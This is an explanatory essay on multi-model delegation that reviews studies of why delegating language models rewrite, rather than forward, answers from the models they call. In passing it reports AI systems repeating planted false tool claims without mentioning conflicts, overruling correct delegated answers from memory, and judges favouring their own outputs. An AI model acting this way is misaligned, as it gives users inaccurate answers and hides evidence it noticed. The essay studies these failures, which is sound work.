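# Why language models prefer their own answers to those of the models they delegate to

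## How a language model delegates a question and returns an answer

In delegation among language models, one model receives a question from a user, sends it to another model, and then gives the user a reply. The other model may be stronger, cheaper or more specialised. *xRouter* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind from Salesforce, built mainly to save money. A small model receives every question and calls larger ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, when the question seems to need them.

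Once the larger model has answered, the small model can pass that answer on word for word or use it to write its own. Qian and colleagues found that models rarely pass the larger model's answer on verbatim.

The model that receives the user's question is the delegating model, also known among engineers as a router, orchestrator or supervisor. A model it calls is a downstream model, or an executor, worker, subagent or expert. The text a downstream model sends back is the delegated answer.

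### From the question to the delegated answer

The model card for Salesforce AI Research's *xRouter* uses an algebra problem as its sample question: if x² + 2x + 1 = 0, what are the values of x? The left side factors as (x + 1)², so the only solution is x = −1. The plural "values" wrongly suggests more than one solution, which makes the question useful for following an answer through the system.

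Before the delegating model generates anything, the program around it adds a list of tools to the question. A tool is a function that the model can call through the program, and the list gives each tool's name, purpose and argument format. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* uses a weather lookup as its example. In a delegating system, the tool runs another language model.

The delegating model then generates either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. In xRouter, the call contains the name of a downstream model, optionally new instructions for it, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The model only writes the call, and the surrounding program reads it and carries it out. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." Lambert's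 *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents* calls the surrounding program a "harness" and describes a present-day language model as trained weights, tools and a harness.

In xRouter, the harness sends the question to the downstream model, retries if the request fails, keeps a log and collects the response. Suppose the downstream model returns "Factor the left side: (x + 1)² = 0. So x = −1, a repeated root."

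The program now calls the delegating model again. The new request must contain everything relevant to the reply: the user's question, the tool call and the delegated answer. This text is the model's context, and the delegated answer is a few more lines of input within it, with a label linking it to the call that produced it. The model then generates either another call or its final reply. xRouter allows at most three turns.

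### Direct answer, synthesis and selection

Qian and colleagues list three ways for the exchange to end. In a direct answer, the delegating model replies without calling any other model. In synthesis, it reads one or more delegated answers and writes a new final answer. In selection, it names one delegated answer, and the program returns that answer to the user word for word. On the algebra question they might look like this:

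| Ending | Last thing the delegating model writes | What the user reads |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "x = −1." | "x = −1." |
| Synthesis | "There is only one value, x = −1, because the equation is (x + 1)² = 0." | The same sentence |
| Selection | A function call that names the stored answer | "Factor the left side: (x + 1)² = 0. So x = −1, a repeated root." |

Synthesis includes both rewording a delegated answer and rejecting it, which are different acts and quite possibly have different causes. The sentence in the table rewords the delegated answer and keeps its content. But the delegating model might instead have written that x is 1 or −1, perhaps because the question uses the word "values", replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. If the delegated answer had been wrong, the model could also have corrected it at this step.

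Copying a subagent's report word for word probably counts as synthesis too, because the main model generates the whole text again. Anthropic's guide to subagents warns that the main model receives a subagent's final report "but may summarize it in its own response", and advises developers who want the exact text to ask for it in the prompt. If the model then copies the report faithfully, the user cannot tell the result from selection. A count of selection calls would miss these copies, and so could understate how often a delegated answer reaches the user intact.

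The delegating model also uses a tool to select an answer. Salesforce AI Research trained its router with more than 20 models as tools, plus a tool for selecting a response. The program stores delegated answers as they come in. To select one, the delegating model generates a function call whose argument identifies it, such as `select_response("gpt-5")` (the names are invented). The program recognises the call, looks up the stored text and submits it as the final reply. The delegating model's last output is one short line, however long the answer is, because it doesn't reproduce the text.

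The delegating model must therefore select an answer whole or not at all. It cannot correct an error in one line and forward the rest. Selecting an answer is also not useful if the delegated question was smaller than the user's. If the delegating model had asked the downstream model only to factor x² + 2x + 1, the reply "(x + 1)²" would be correct but would not answer the user's question.

LangChain, a company that makes software for building such systems, offers a device like xRouter's, a tool with which a supervisor can forward a worker's message by name. According to the page for LangChain's *create_forward_message_tool*, forwarding avoids the loss of information that comes with rewriting and can save some tokens.

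Another toolkit, LlamaIndex, has a setting that produces much the same result for the user but leaves the decision to the developer. LlamaIndex's *Controlling Agent Reasoning Loop with Return Direct Tools* explains that a developer can mark a tool in advance so that its output goes straight to the user. If the model calls only that tool, the loop ends without another model call, so the model can't judge the output. The developer has already decided that whatever the tool returns will be good enough, whereas with selection the delegating model judges the answer after it arrives.

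### Routing and handoffs

Strictly speaking, a router picks a model from the question alone, before any answer exists. A router can be as simple as a small classifier that predicts which of the available models would get the question right and picks the cheapest of those. Such a classifier can misjudge the question or the models, but it never assesses whether an answer is reliable.

The term "router" is used loosely. The small model in xRouter is called a router although it also handles the answers that come back, and the "router" pattern in LangChain's guide *Multi-agent* ends with a synthesis of the results. Choosing a model and handling its reply are separate decisions, and a system can pick models well and still make poor use of their answers.

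In a handoff, the downstream model replies to the user directly. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* says a developer must first choose which agent is responsible for the final answer. In its example, a triage agent can pass a customer to a billing agent or a refund agent, which then takes over that branch of the conversation. Alternatively, a manager agent can use the specialist as a tool and keep control of the reply.

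The user may read the same words after a handoff as after selection, but the delegating model bases its decision on different information. It hands off the question before the specialist has answered, so it decides based on what the specialist is generally good at. In selection, it can judge the particular answer. The conversation also continues differently. In LangChain's example, a user orders coffee and then orders it again. After a handoff, the coffee agent is still active and can handle the second order immediately, whereas a main agent that uses the coffee agent as a tool has to repeat the whole cycle.

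### Tokens, reinforcement learning and calibration

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Input tokens are the context the model starts from. Output tokens are those it generates, including tool calls and any reasoning it writes before the final reply.

A language model takes longer to generate text than to read it. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that a model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, but then runs in full once for every new token, because each token depends on the ones before it. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) analyses one way to reduce this delay, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses in a single pass. Generating text is still slower than reading the prompt, and usually more expensive. In *The Cost of Context*, Ruf and Detyniecki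 (2026) measured the electricity that two small models used and found that an output token used more than a hundred times as much as an input token. They ran one request at a time, and the gap should be smaller on commercial servers that process many requests together.

Synthesis requires two rounds of writing. The downstream model writes an answer, and the delegating model processes it and writes its own version. Selection reduces the second round to a function call, but the delegating model must still process the downstream answer and may write a good deal of reasoning before it selects one.

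Whether a model calls tools at all, and which ones, depends on how its developers trained it; Lambert describes tool use as a trained skill. One way to train it, and the one behind xRouter, is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A rule gives each attempt a score, the reward, and training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. The rule that Qian and colleagues use is

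$$R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{binary}} \times (K - \lambda C)$$

Here R_binary is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, K is a fixed bonus for success, C is the cost of the calls to other models, and λ is the weight given to that cost. With illustrative values of K = 10 and λ = 2, a correct answer gets a reward of 10 if it needed no calls and 8 if its calls cost one unit. A wrong answer gets 0 whatever its calls cost, so spending less on calls raises the reward only when the answer is correct.

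Reinforcement learning can work only on attempts the model makes. If a model never generates a selection call during training, it cannot be rewarded for one, and selection will not become more common even if it would have scored well.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often its answers are right. The model may state its confidence, or researchers may measure it from the probabilities the model assigns to its output. If about 80 per cent of the answers a model gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only half are correct, it is overconfident. Even a weak model can be well calibrated, for example if it is right three times in ten and reports 30 per cent confidence. But if it reports 30 per cent on every question, the figure does not help in deciding which questions to delegate.

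After a model receives a delegated answer, it needs two such estimates, one for that answer and one for the answer it would give itself. A model that estimates its own answers well may not estimate another model's equally well.

### Why models seldom select, and whether they should

Models seldom select one of the answers they receive instead of writing their own. Qian and colleagues suggest, as "one plausible explanation", that models inherently prefer to construct their own answers. The habit of rewriting could also come from training that rewarded writing and rarely sampled anything else, or from how a particular system presents its tools. A developer who wanted to change the habit would need to know which of these causes it.

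The other question is whether models should select a delegated answer more often instead of rewriting it, and the reason they rewrite does little to settle this. It depends mainly on whether the rewritten answers are better than the delegated ones by enough to justify the extra writing. A model that is biased towards its own words might still improve most of the answers it receives, while one that rewrites only as a side effect of training, without any such preference, might regularly make good answers worse.

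## What has been observed when models receive a delegated answer

The observation that models rarely select a delegated answer comes from a set of pie charts. Qian and colleagues tested their trained router and several untrained models as the delegating model, and charted how often each one answered directly, wrote a synthesis or selected a delegated answer. Five of the six benchmarks they used test mathematics, including AIME-24, a set of problems from a 2024 competition for strong high-school students. The sixth, HumanEval+, tests the writing of short computer programs.

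The trained router was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, further trained with reinforcement learning. The untrained models included the same Qwen model before that training, the slightly larger Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. All of them could call the same dozen models, including GPT-5.

After training, the router mostly alternated between direct answers and synthesis. The untrained models, especially the GPT models, mostly answered directly, although they were instructed to delegate when uncertain. None of the models selected often. Selection was also rare during the router's training, so training doesn't seem to have removed an early habit of selecting.

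The charts show little about how the untrained GPT models treat a delegated answer, because these models seldom received one. If a model delegates 4 questions out of 100 and selects the delegated answer for one of them, it has done so on 1 per cent of all questions, but on a quarter of those where it could have. Some models made no calls on some benchmarks, so they had no delegated answers to select.

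Answering directly was a reasonable choice for GPT-5, which was one of the strongest models in the pool. It was a much worse choice for GPT-4o, which got 22 per cent of the AIME-24 problems right as a delegating model. GPT-4o could have called GPT-5, which got 89 per cent in the same role. The trained router, a far smaller model than GPT-5, got between 74 and 81 per cent. GPT-4o's main problem was probably that it didn't ask for help, and how it would have handled the reply hardly mattered.

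The trained router is better evidence, because it delegated regularly and still rarely selected another model's answer. On some benchmarks it spread its calls over as many as seven models. The two untrained Qwen models delegated somewhat more than the GPT models, and more than three quarters of their calls went to GPT-5. In those cases a small model had an answer from a much stronger one and still usually wrote its own. Qian and colleagues switched off parallel and chained calls to save time and money, so in most cases the delegating model probably had only one answer, which it could pass on or rewrite.

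The paper's explanation, that models inherently prefer to construct their own answers, is a conjecture. It reports no experiment that could separate a preference from other causes, for example by rewarding selection during training or by varying how the selection tool works. Its text gives no selection rates, so "rarely" could mean one answer in a hundred or one in fifteen.

Qian and colleagues say their router settled into a routine where it analyses the question, picks a model and formats the response. The word "formats" suggests that much of the synthesis was light rewording, but they do not report how often synthesis kept the content of the delegated answer.

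### How often models challenge an answer or ask again

A year later, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, studied what delegating models do with the content of the answers they receive. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, and two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B, on small batches of factual questions, such as the publication years of five books, the ages at which people won Nobel Prizes, the economic growth of four countries in a given year, or the launch years of four products. Each topic had one set of questions about facts from before the models' training data ended and another about later facts, which the models could not have memorised.

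Each model answered the questions in four set-ups. In the first it had no tools, and in the second it could search the web. In the third it had to delegate every question to a downstream model, and in the fourth it could either delegate a question or answer it from memory. In the last two set-ups, only the downstream models could search the web. Each downstream model was a fresh copy of the delegating model and returned its final answer without the searches behind it.

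Delegation did not generally help. On the older facts, models that searched for themselves got 77 per cent right on average, the same as with forced delegation, compared with 74 per cent with optional delegation. On the newer facts, models that searched for themselves got 75 per cent right, compared with 66 per cent with forced delegation and 64 per cent with optional delegation. Without tools, models got 53 per cent right on the older facts and 1 per cent on the newer ones.

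The averages combine very different results from individual models. GPT-5 got 89 per cent of the newer growth figures right when it searched for itself and only 35 per cent when it had to delegate. Qwen, however, did better with forced delegation than with its own searches in six of eight comparisons.

Many of the errors behind these losses arose before the delegating model received an answer. Asked about the 2026 novel *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 told the downstream model to find the release year of a song with the same title. The downstream model correctly replied 2015, which was useless for the question about the novel. In another case, GPT-5 asked about a film called *The Calamity Club*, when the user had meant a 2026 novel. The novel appeared three times in the downstream model's search results, but that model guessed 1913, and GPT-5 adopted the guess when a little more distrust would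 have helped.

Delegating models also couldn't see what had gone wrong during a search. When a website refused access, a model that did its own searching still got about 73 per cent of the affected items right, compared with 54 per cent when it was forced to delegate.

Stojanovska and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read what the delegating models wrote immediately after receiving an answer. They counted an answer as challenged if the delegating model expressed doubt about it or gave a different answer. They separately counted re-delegation, where the delegating model immediately sent the same task out again.

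| Share of delegated answers | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged, all answers | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Challenged, correct answers only | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Task sent out again, all answers | 6.6% | 8.6% |
| Task sent out again, correct answers only | 6.4% | 8.8% |

Models challenged correct answers much less often than answers in general, so most of the answers they challenged were wrong, but they left most wrong answers unchallenged. When models delegated, about three quarters of their final answers on older facts were right. If the delegated answers were right about as often, the figures in the table imply that models challenged only about one wrong answer in ten.

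Models re-delegated after correct answers almost exactly as often as after answers overall, so re-delegation hardly depended on whether the answer was right. GPT-5 re-delegated most, on up to 54 per cent of tasks in the older growth figures condition. Its final accuracy there was 97 or 98 per cent, so most of the extra calls can't have corrected anything. Asking again can still be sensible when a model can't check the first answer, and the delegating model had no web access.

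Claude and Qwen mainly challenged answers, while GPT-5 and GPT-OSS rarely challenged them but often asked again. Part of this difference could arise because OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's full reasoning, which may have contained doubts that the judge couldn't see. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-OSS is an open model with visible reasoning and it behaved in much the same way.

GPT-OSS also gave the clearest example of a model overruling a correct answer. Asked when the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out, the downstream model correctly answered 2016. The delegating model wrote in its reasoning that it thought the year was 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." It had only its memory to go on, while the downstream model could search the web. A model that prefers its own answers would be expected to behave this way, but such cases were very rare. Models challenged about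 three in every thousand correct answers on the older facts.

Two features of the experiment may have kept that number low. The instructions described the downstream model as a specialist in factual questions, which gave the delegating model a reason to believe it. Each model also delegated to a copy of itself, a restriction Stojanovska and colleagues adopted to keep the number of combinations manageable.

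The second feature matters more for self-preference. In xRouter, a small Qwen model often received answers from GPT-5. In *Lost in Delegation*, GPT-5 received answers from GPT-5, written in its own style and based on the same training, with web search as the only real difference. If models favour text that resembles their own, they would be more willing to accept such answers. They might challenge a different model's answers more often, but a clearly stronger model's less often. An experiment in which every model delegates to itself can't distinguish these possibilities.

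### Rejecting, rechecking and rewording

A delegating model can reword a delegated answer, reject its content, or recheck it by sending the question out again. If the delegated answer is that a novel is from 2016, a model that writes "2016" next to the title in a list of five books has only reworded the answer, while one that writes "2022" has rejected it. A model that rechecks may then accept or reject the new answer.

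Rewording, rechecking and rejecting a delegated answer also have different drawbacks. Rewording uses some output tokens and can introduce copying errors. Rechecking requires another call to a downstream model, including all the searches that model runs. Rejecting an answer may take almost no extra computation, but it turns a right answer into a wrong one whenever the delegating model is mistaken.

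Xrouter's charts show only whether the delegating model used its selection tool, so they can't distinguish these cases. Stojanovska and colleagues measured rejection and rechecking more directly, but they couldn't count selections because their delegating models had only a tool for calling a downstream model. Those models were instructed to combine the answers into a final solution.

Low rejection and rare selection are therefore compatible. Given a thousand correct delegated answers about older facts, a delegating model with the rates in *Lost in Delegation* would challenge about 3 and ask again on about 64. It could not select any, and the user would read the delegating model's own wording throughout. Counting only selections would suggest that the model never relied on its downstream models, even though it objected to almost nothing they wrote.

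xRouter's router may have accepted nearly all of GPT-5's answers and rewritten the text each time, or it may have regularly overruled GPT-5.

Planting an error and looking for it in the final answer is a more direct way to test whether content survives rewriting. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. In one experiment, each model had to summarise three documents and could ask a downstream model for a five-sentence summary of each. The researchers replaced a main claim in that summary with a false one. For example, they changed a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, so that it described the Transformer as using convolution, an older technique, instead of attention.

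On average, the delegating models carried 40.1 per cent of these false claims into their own summaries. On items they had got right without help, they did so 26.8 per cent of the time. They rewrote the text but kept the mistake, which is the opposite of what one would expect if rewriting were a sign of distrust.

In the other 60 per cent of cases, some of the false claims were probably omitted rather than rejected, because a summary of three documents has to leave things out. When Yang and colleagues instead asked questions about a long document and planted a false claim in the downstream model's report on it, the delegating models adopted the claim in 94.7 per cent of cases. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that omission is a large part of why the rate was lower for summaries.

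Yang and colleagues also tested whether the way the information arrived mattered. They gave six models the same false summaries as the result of a tool call, as information from the user, or as background text. The models adopted the false claims at rates of 39.0 per cent for tool results, 36.7 per cent for information from the user and 37.4 per cent for background text. If models discounted a text because it came from a downstream model, the rate for tool results should have been clearly lower than the other two.

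Models sometimes use an answer they have openly questioned. In a separate arithmetic experiment, Yang and colleagues tampered with the output of a tool that runs computer code. They read the reasoning of two Qwen models in the runs where the models gave the user the false number. In 88 to 96 per cent of those runs the models had noted that something didn't fit, and in 64 to 73 per cent they had mentioned the correct value. The tool was a program and not another language model, but the result shows why challenge rates can't be read as rejection rates. Stojanovska and colleagues' challenge rates include answers that a model questioned and then used, so the rejection rates in their experiment can be no higher than the challenge rates they report.

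In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model read several attempts at the same question and synthesized a new answer from them. The new answer differed from the most common answer among the attempts on only 5 to 7 per cent of questions. These attempts weren't delegated answers from a different model, so the figure may not carry over to delegation, but it fits the view that synthesis usually leaves the content unchanged.

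Models seem to resist each other's answers more when they discuss a problem as equals. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models talk for four rounds, then took a majority vote. On five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the teams scored between 6.3 and 41.1 per cent below their best member. Larger teams did worse, and telling the team which member was the expert did not close the gap. In the transcripts, the other members looked for a compromise between the expert's view and their own.

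Pappu and colleagues studied group discussion rather than delegation, and one difference between the two may explain much of the contrast. They collected each member's opinion before the discussion began, so every model already had its own answer when it saw the expert's. A delegating model often asks because it has no answer. In the case of the 2016 novel, the delegating model did have an answer from memory, and it overruled the downstream model.

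### Systems that make selection compulsory

Nobody seems to have published a direct count of selection since xRouter. Such a count would have to record whether the delegating model received an answer it could have passed on whole, whether that answer was right, and whether the final reply repeated it, reworded it or changed its content.

Two systems from autumn 2026 prevent the delegating model from returning its own answer. In *ODSA* (2026), the delegating model never tries to solve the problem. It sends out instructions, receives the solutions as numbered candidates, and finishes by accepting one of them. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta whose delegating model can end a run only by naming an output already in memory. To return a different answer, or the same answer in better words, it has to get a downstream model to write it.

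Both systems require the model to select an answer every time, so their selection rates don't show what models would do if they could also write the answer themselves. Models can nevertheless work under this rule. On ProgramBench, which tests whether models can reconstruct computer programs, GPT-5.5 scored 71.5 per cent in Meta's system and 58.0 per cent in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Compulsory selection doesn't explain the whole difference. Dahal and colleagues also built a simpler version that ends with compulsory selection, and it scored 63.7 per cent.

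A habit of rewriting could persist even under this rule, because the delegating model can request a revision of an answer that was already good enough. Dahal and colleagues describe a possible failure in which the delegating model has a correct proof in memory but submits a flawed revision of it. Their system records which earlier outputs went into each later one, so researchers could count how often this happens when the outputs can be graded.

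## The view that models favour their own answers

Qian and colleagues did not test whether models prefer their own answers, so the evidence has to come from experiments on other tasks. In some, models kept an answer because they could see they had already given it. In others, they rated their own texts above those of other models.

### Sticking with a visible answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. Each question offered two options, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. After Gemma chose one, a second message gave it another language model's answer and that model's accuracy, which ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. Gemma could then keep its answer or change it.

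The researchers made up the adviser, including its answers and its accuracy, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no opinion. They also controlled whether Gemma could see its own first answer, by either leaving it in the conversation or replacing it with "xx". Replacing the answer in effect erased it, because a language model, unlike a person, has only the text in its context to tell it what it just said.

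Gemma changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when it could see its earlier answer and in 32.5 per cent when it could not. The questions and the advice were the same, so the quality of the answers can't explain the gap. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from human psychology. A model with this bias is more confident in an answer, and less willing to change it, because it can see that it has already given that answer.

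Both averages include cases where the adviser agreed or gave no opinion. With its answer in view, Gemma never changed its mind in those cases, so the whole 13.1 per cent comes from disagreement. The other models look less alike when the comparison covers only opposing advice:

| Answers changed after opposing advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
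| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o changed its answer almost every time an adviser opposed it, whether or not it could see that answer. Its bias appeared mainly when the adviser gave no opinion. In those cases, it changed 35.2 per cent of hidden answers and 0.7 per cent of visible ones.

Seeing their first answer also raised the models' confidence in it, by 21 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B and 14 for GPT-4o, even though the answer gave them no new evidence about the city's latitude. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities each model assigned to the two options.

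The researchers tested whether Gemma was simply copying whatever answer it saw. They gave it a trivial task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed this planted answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when its real answer was visible, so it was still reading the question. They also tested whether the bias arose because text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the model. The bias was about as large as before when they invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, which put all the relevant information in the context.

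In the most important control, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible first answer came from another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2 per cent of cases when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden, so the bias had disappeared. This is the best evidence that models treat an answer differently because it is their own. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the researchers also told Gemma that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have made the visible answer easier to abandon. The original prompt included no such remark about Gemma's own answer.

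Other papers report similar findings. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tested 19 models on tasks adapted from studies of people and found that the models may evaluate options in ways that support their initial choices. A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), concluded that the confidence a model states depends more on its commitment to an answer than on whether the answer is right.

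### Overreacting to disagreement

The same experiments also found that Gemma overreacted to opposing advice, which seems to contradict the bias. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma with a Bayesian observer, an ideal reasoner that uses the laws of probability to combine its initial confidence with the adviser's stated accuracy. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. When Gemma could see the answer, the ratio was 2.0 after subtracting the boost from seeing it. Supporting advice had nearly the right effect, with a ratio of about 1.1.

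An adviser that is right half the time on two-option questions is no better than chance. When such an adviser disagreed, Gemma still dropped its hidden answer more often than not, unless its initial confidence was above about 77 per cent. When the adviser was 70 per cent accurate, this threshold rose to about 96 per cent.

Both effects can hold at once because they have different triggers and push confidence in opposite directions. Suppose Gemma is 75 per cent confident in its first answer, and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees. An ideal reasoner's confidence would drop to about 56 per cent, and it would narrowly keep the answer. If Gemma can't see its first answer, its confidence falls 2.58 times as far, to about 27 per cent, and it switches. If it can see the answer, its confidence rises about 21 points as a result but falls about 38 because of the advice, so it ends just under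 60 per cent and keeps the answer.

The example is invented and uses averages, but the measured results have the same pattern. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. The bias towards its own answer therefore brought its confidence closer to the ideal in this situation.

A model that delegates can therefore favour its own answers and still give them up easily. If it hasn't yet written an answer, only the overreaction remains, which biases it towards the delegated answer.

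### Judges that favour their own texts

Developers often use language models to judge the output of other models, and sometimes a model also judges its own. Self-preference is a tendency to favour one's own output more than its quality warrants. A strong model may keep choosing its own answers because they are better, which makes self-preference hard to detect.

Researchers control for an answer's quality in several ways. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares how different judges rank the same answer. If outside judges place an answer third on average and the model that wrote it places it first, the difference of two ranks can't come from the answer's quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses a panel of outside models as the standard. This method is only as reliable as the panel, whose members have biases too.

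Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, used questions with known answers instead. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each model then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct, and saw every pair in both orders. DeepSeek-V3, the most capable of the five, judged its own answer better in 73 per cent of its comparisons with the other models, but its answer was correct in only 66 per cent. The weaker models underrated their own answers.

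Mahbub and Feng also asked the judges which answer in each pair they had written. When a judge's own answer was wrong, preferring it correlated with recognising it, at 0.63, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The researchers then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. This made the judges less likely to recognise their own answers and less likely to prefer the wrong ones. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so a loss of quality can't be the main reason for the change.

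Self-preference rose, however, when Mahbub and Feng removed the differences in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer. The judges then apparently favoured the answer whose content they agreed with. This is hard to call a bias towards oneself, since anyone who believes an answer will tend to prefer it to one they think is wrong.

Models may also be poor at recognising their own writing. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to say which of ten models had written a text, and they did little better than chance. When asked only whether a text was theirs, most rarely said yes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies, whose results conflict. Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to recognise their own text and that this ability correlated with self-preference, while Davidson and colleagues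 found that models asked to pick out their own answer picked the one they thought best. If Mahbub and Feng's judges did the same, their apparent self-recognition would correlate with self-preference even though no model recognised its own writing.

A simpler explanation is that models favour familiar wording. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work linking self-preference to perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. A model writes words to which it assigns high probability, so its own texts tend to have low perplexity. If a judge model gives higher marks to predictable text, it will favour its own writing even without identifying the author. It should also favour texts by closely related models, and *Who Judges Matters* cites several studies that found this preference.

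Most of the measured self-preference may come from models' difficulty in telling which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model that got a question wrong is often also bad at judging answers to it, so it may vote for its own wrong answer by mistake. To measure this effect, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and recorded how often the judge voted for it. Subtracting this baseline left only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference over 37,448 comparisons, which included repeats of four earlier studies.

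Their results include Qwen2.5-7B, the model from which Qian and colleagues trained their router. On mathematics problems it had got wrong, it gave its own answer an average 49.7 per cent chance of being better than a correct one, compared with about 40 per cent for other models' wrong answers. The difference of 9 points is based on only 29 problems and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. On Mahbub and Feng's reading questions, the same model rated its own wrong answers slightly lower than those of other models.

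Larger models showed more real self-preference. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers by 19 points and Llama 3.3 70B by 23. But GPT-4 was harder on its own weaker summaries of news articles. Judges do seem to prefer their own answers somewhat, but much less than the early studies suggested, and the effect varies a lot between models and tasks.

### Memory against supplied text

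A delegating model may also be able to answer from memory when it receives a different answer from outside. If models generally favoured their own answers, they should often give the answer from memory rather than the one in the supplied text.

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin et al., 2026) tested this with 542 factual questions and five small open models. Each model first had to answer from memory, guessing if necessary. In a separate run, it received the same question with a tool result that the researchers had made correct or incorrect. They therefore knew in every case whether the model's memory and the tool were right, and could distinguish sensible trust in the tool from blind trust.

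When a tool gave a wrong result, the four models trained to follow instructions kept their own correct answer in only 6.5 to 17.1 per cent of cases, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the lowest. In a single test, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, kept its correct answer in 21 per cent of cases. When the tool was right and their memory was wrong, the four models followed the tool in 86.0 to 93.1 per cent of cases.

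When the models repeated a wrong tool result, they also did not mention that it conflicted with their earlier answer. Two annotators read 120 such responses and found no exceptions. In two of four model families, a probe of the model's internal state found the correct answer still ranked near the top while the model wrote the wrong one, so these models had not simply lost access to the correct answer.

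*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar loss. On questions that models would otherwise have got right, supplying references cut the rate of correct answers from 76 to 22 per cent in one comparison and from 100 to 41 per cent in another.

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, found less deference to tools. They asked each model to answer once from memory and once with tools, then showed it both answers and asked it to resolve any conflict. GPT-4o was about as likely to keep a wrong answer from memory as to adopt a wrong one from a tool, at roughly 42 per cent each. Three other models almost never took a tool's answer over a correct one from memory.

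Cheng and colleagues scored whether each answer was right but did not fix in advance which answers would be right, which affects how to read their results. For the three models that almost never made that mistake, memory was right far more often than the tool when the two disagreed. With QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, only the memory was right on 33.4 per cent of all questions and only the tool on 5.6 per cent, so distrusting the tool was usually sensible for that model.

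Another difference between the two studies is that Cheng and colleagues showed the model its earlier answer, while Varlamov and colleagues did not. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that a model would resist more when it can see that answer, but the models and questions in the two studies differ too much to attribute the whole contrast to this.

### From these experiments to delegation

Choice-supportive bias requires a prior answer. A model that delegates straight away doesn't have one, so its position is closest to that of Gemma when its first answer was hidden. In that condition, Gemma followed opposing advice 85 per cent of the time. The bias could matter if the delegating model drafts an answer in its reasoning before the call and the draft stays in its context. It could also arise after the call, as when a model in *Lost in Delegation* wrote down a year from memory and used it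 to overrule the correct answer it had received, 2016.

Even then, models are most likely to delegate the questions they are unsure about, at least if they follow instructions like xRouter's. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model is more likely to change its answer when its initial confidence is low, so the bias should be weakest on the questions where delegation is most useful.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rated the same text more favourably when it appeared in their own earlier turn of the conversation, while merely telling them that they had written it had little effect. A draft in the model's own turn might therefore get an advantage that a delegated answer wouldn't, because a delegated answer normally arrives as a tool result, outside that turn.

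The larger problem is that choice-supportive bias concerns the content of an answer. When Gemma accepted its adviser's choice, it still wrote "My final answer is: a" itself, because the experiment had no way to forward the adviser's message. An unbiased model would have done the same. The bias could explain why a delegating model rejects an answer, which Stojanovska and colleagues found to be rare, but not why a model that accepts an answer writes it out again.

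Self-preference in judges is a form of selection, because a judge compares two finished texts and picks one, even though the focus on whole texts makes it seem more relevant to rewording. The delegating model has only one finished text and has to decide whether to write another. To prefer its own version before writing it, the model would have to expect that version to be better, and none of the judging experiments measured such an expectation.

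Familiar wording also doesn't explain why a model rewrites another model's answer. If a small Qwen model rewrites an answer from GPT-5, it will assign the new wording a high probability because it generated that wording, whatever caused the rewrite.

### An experiment to separate the causes
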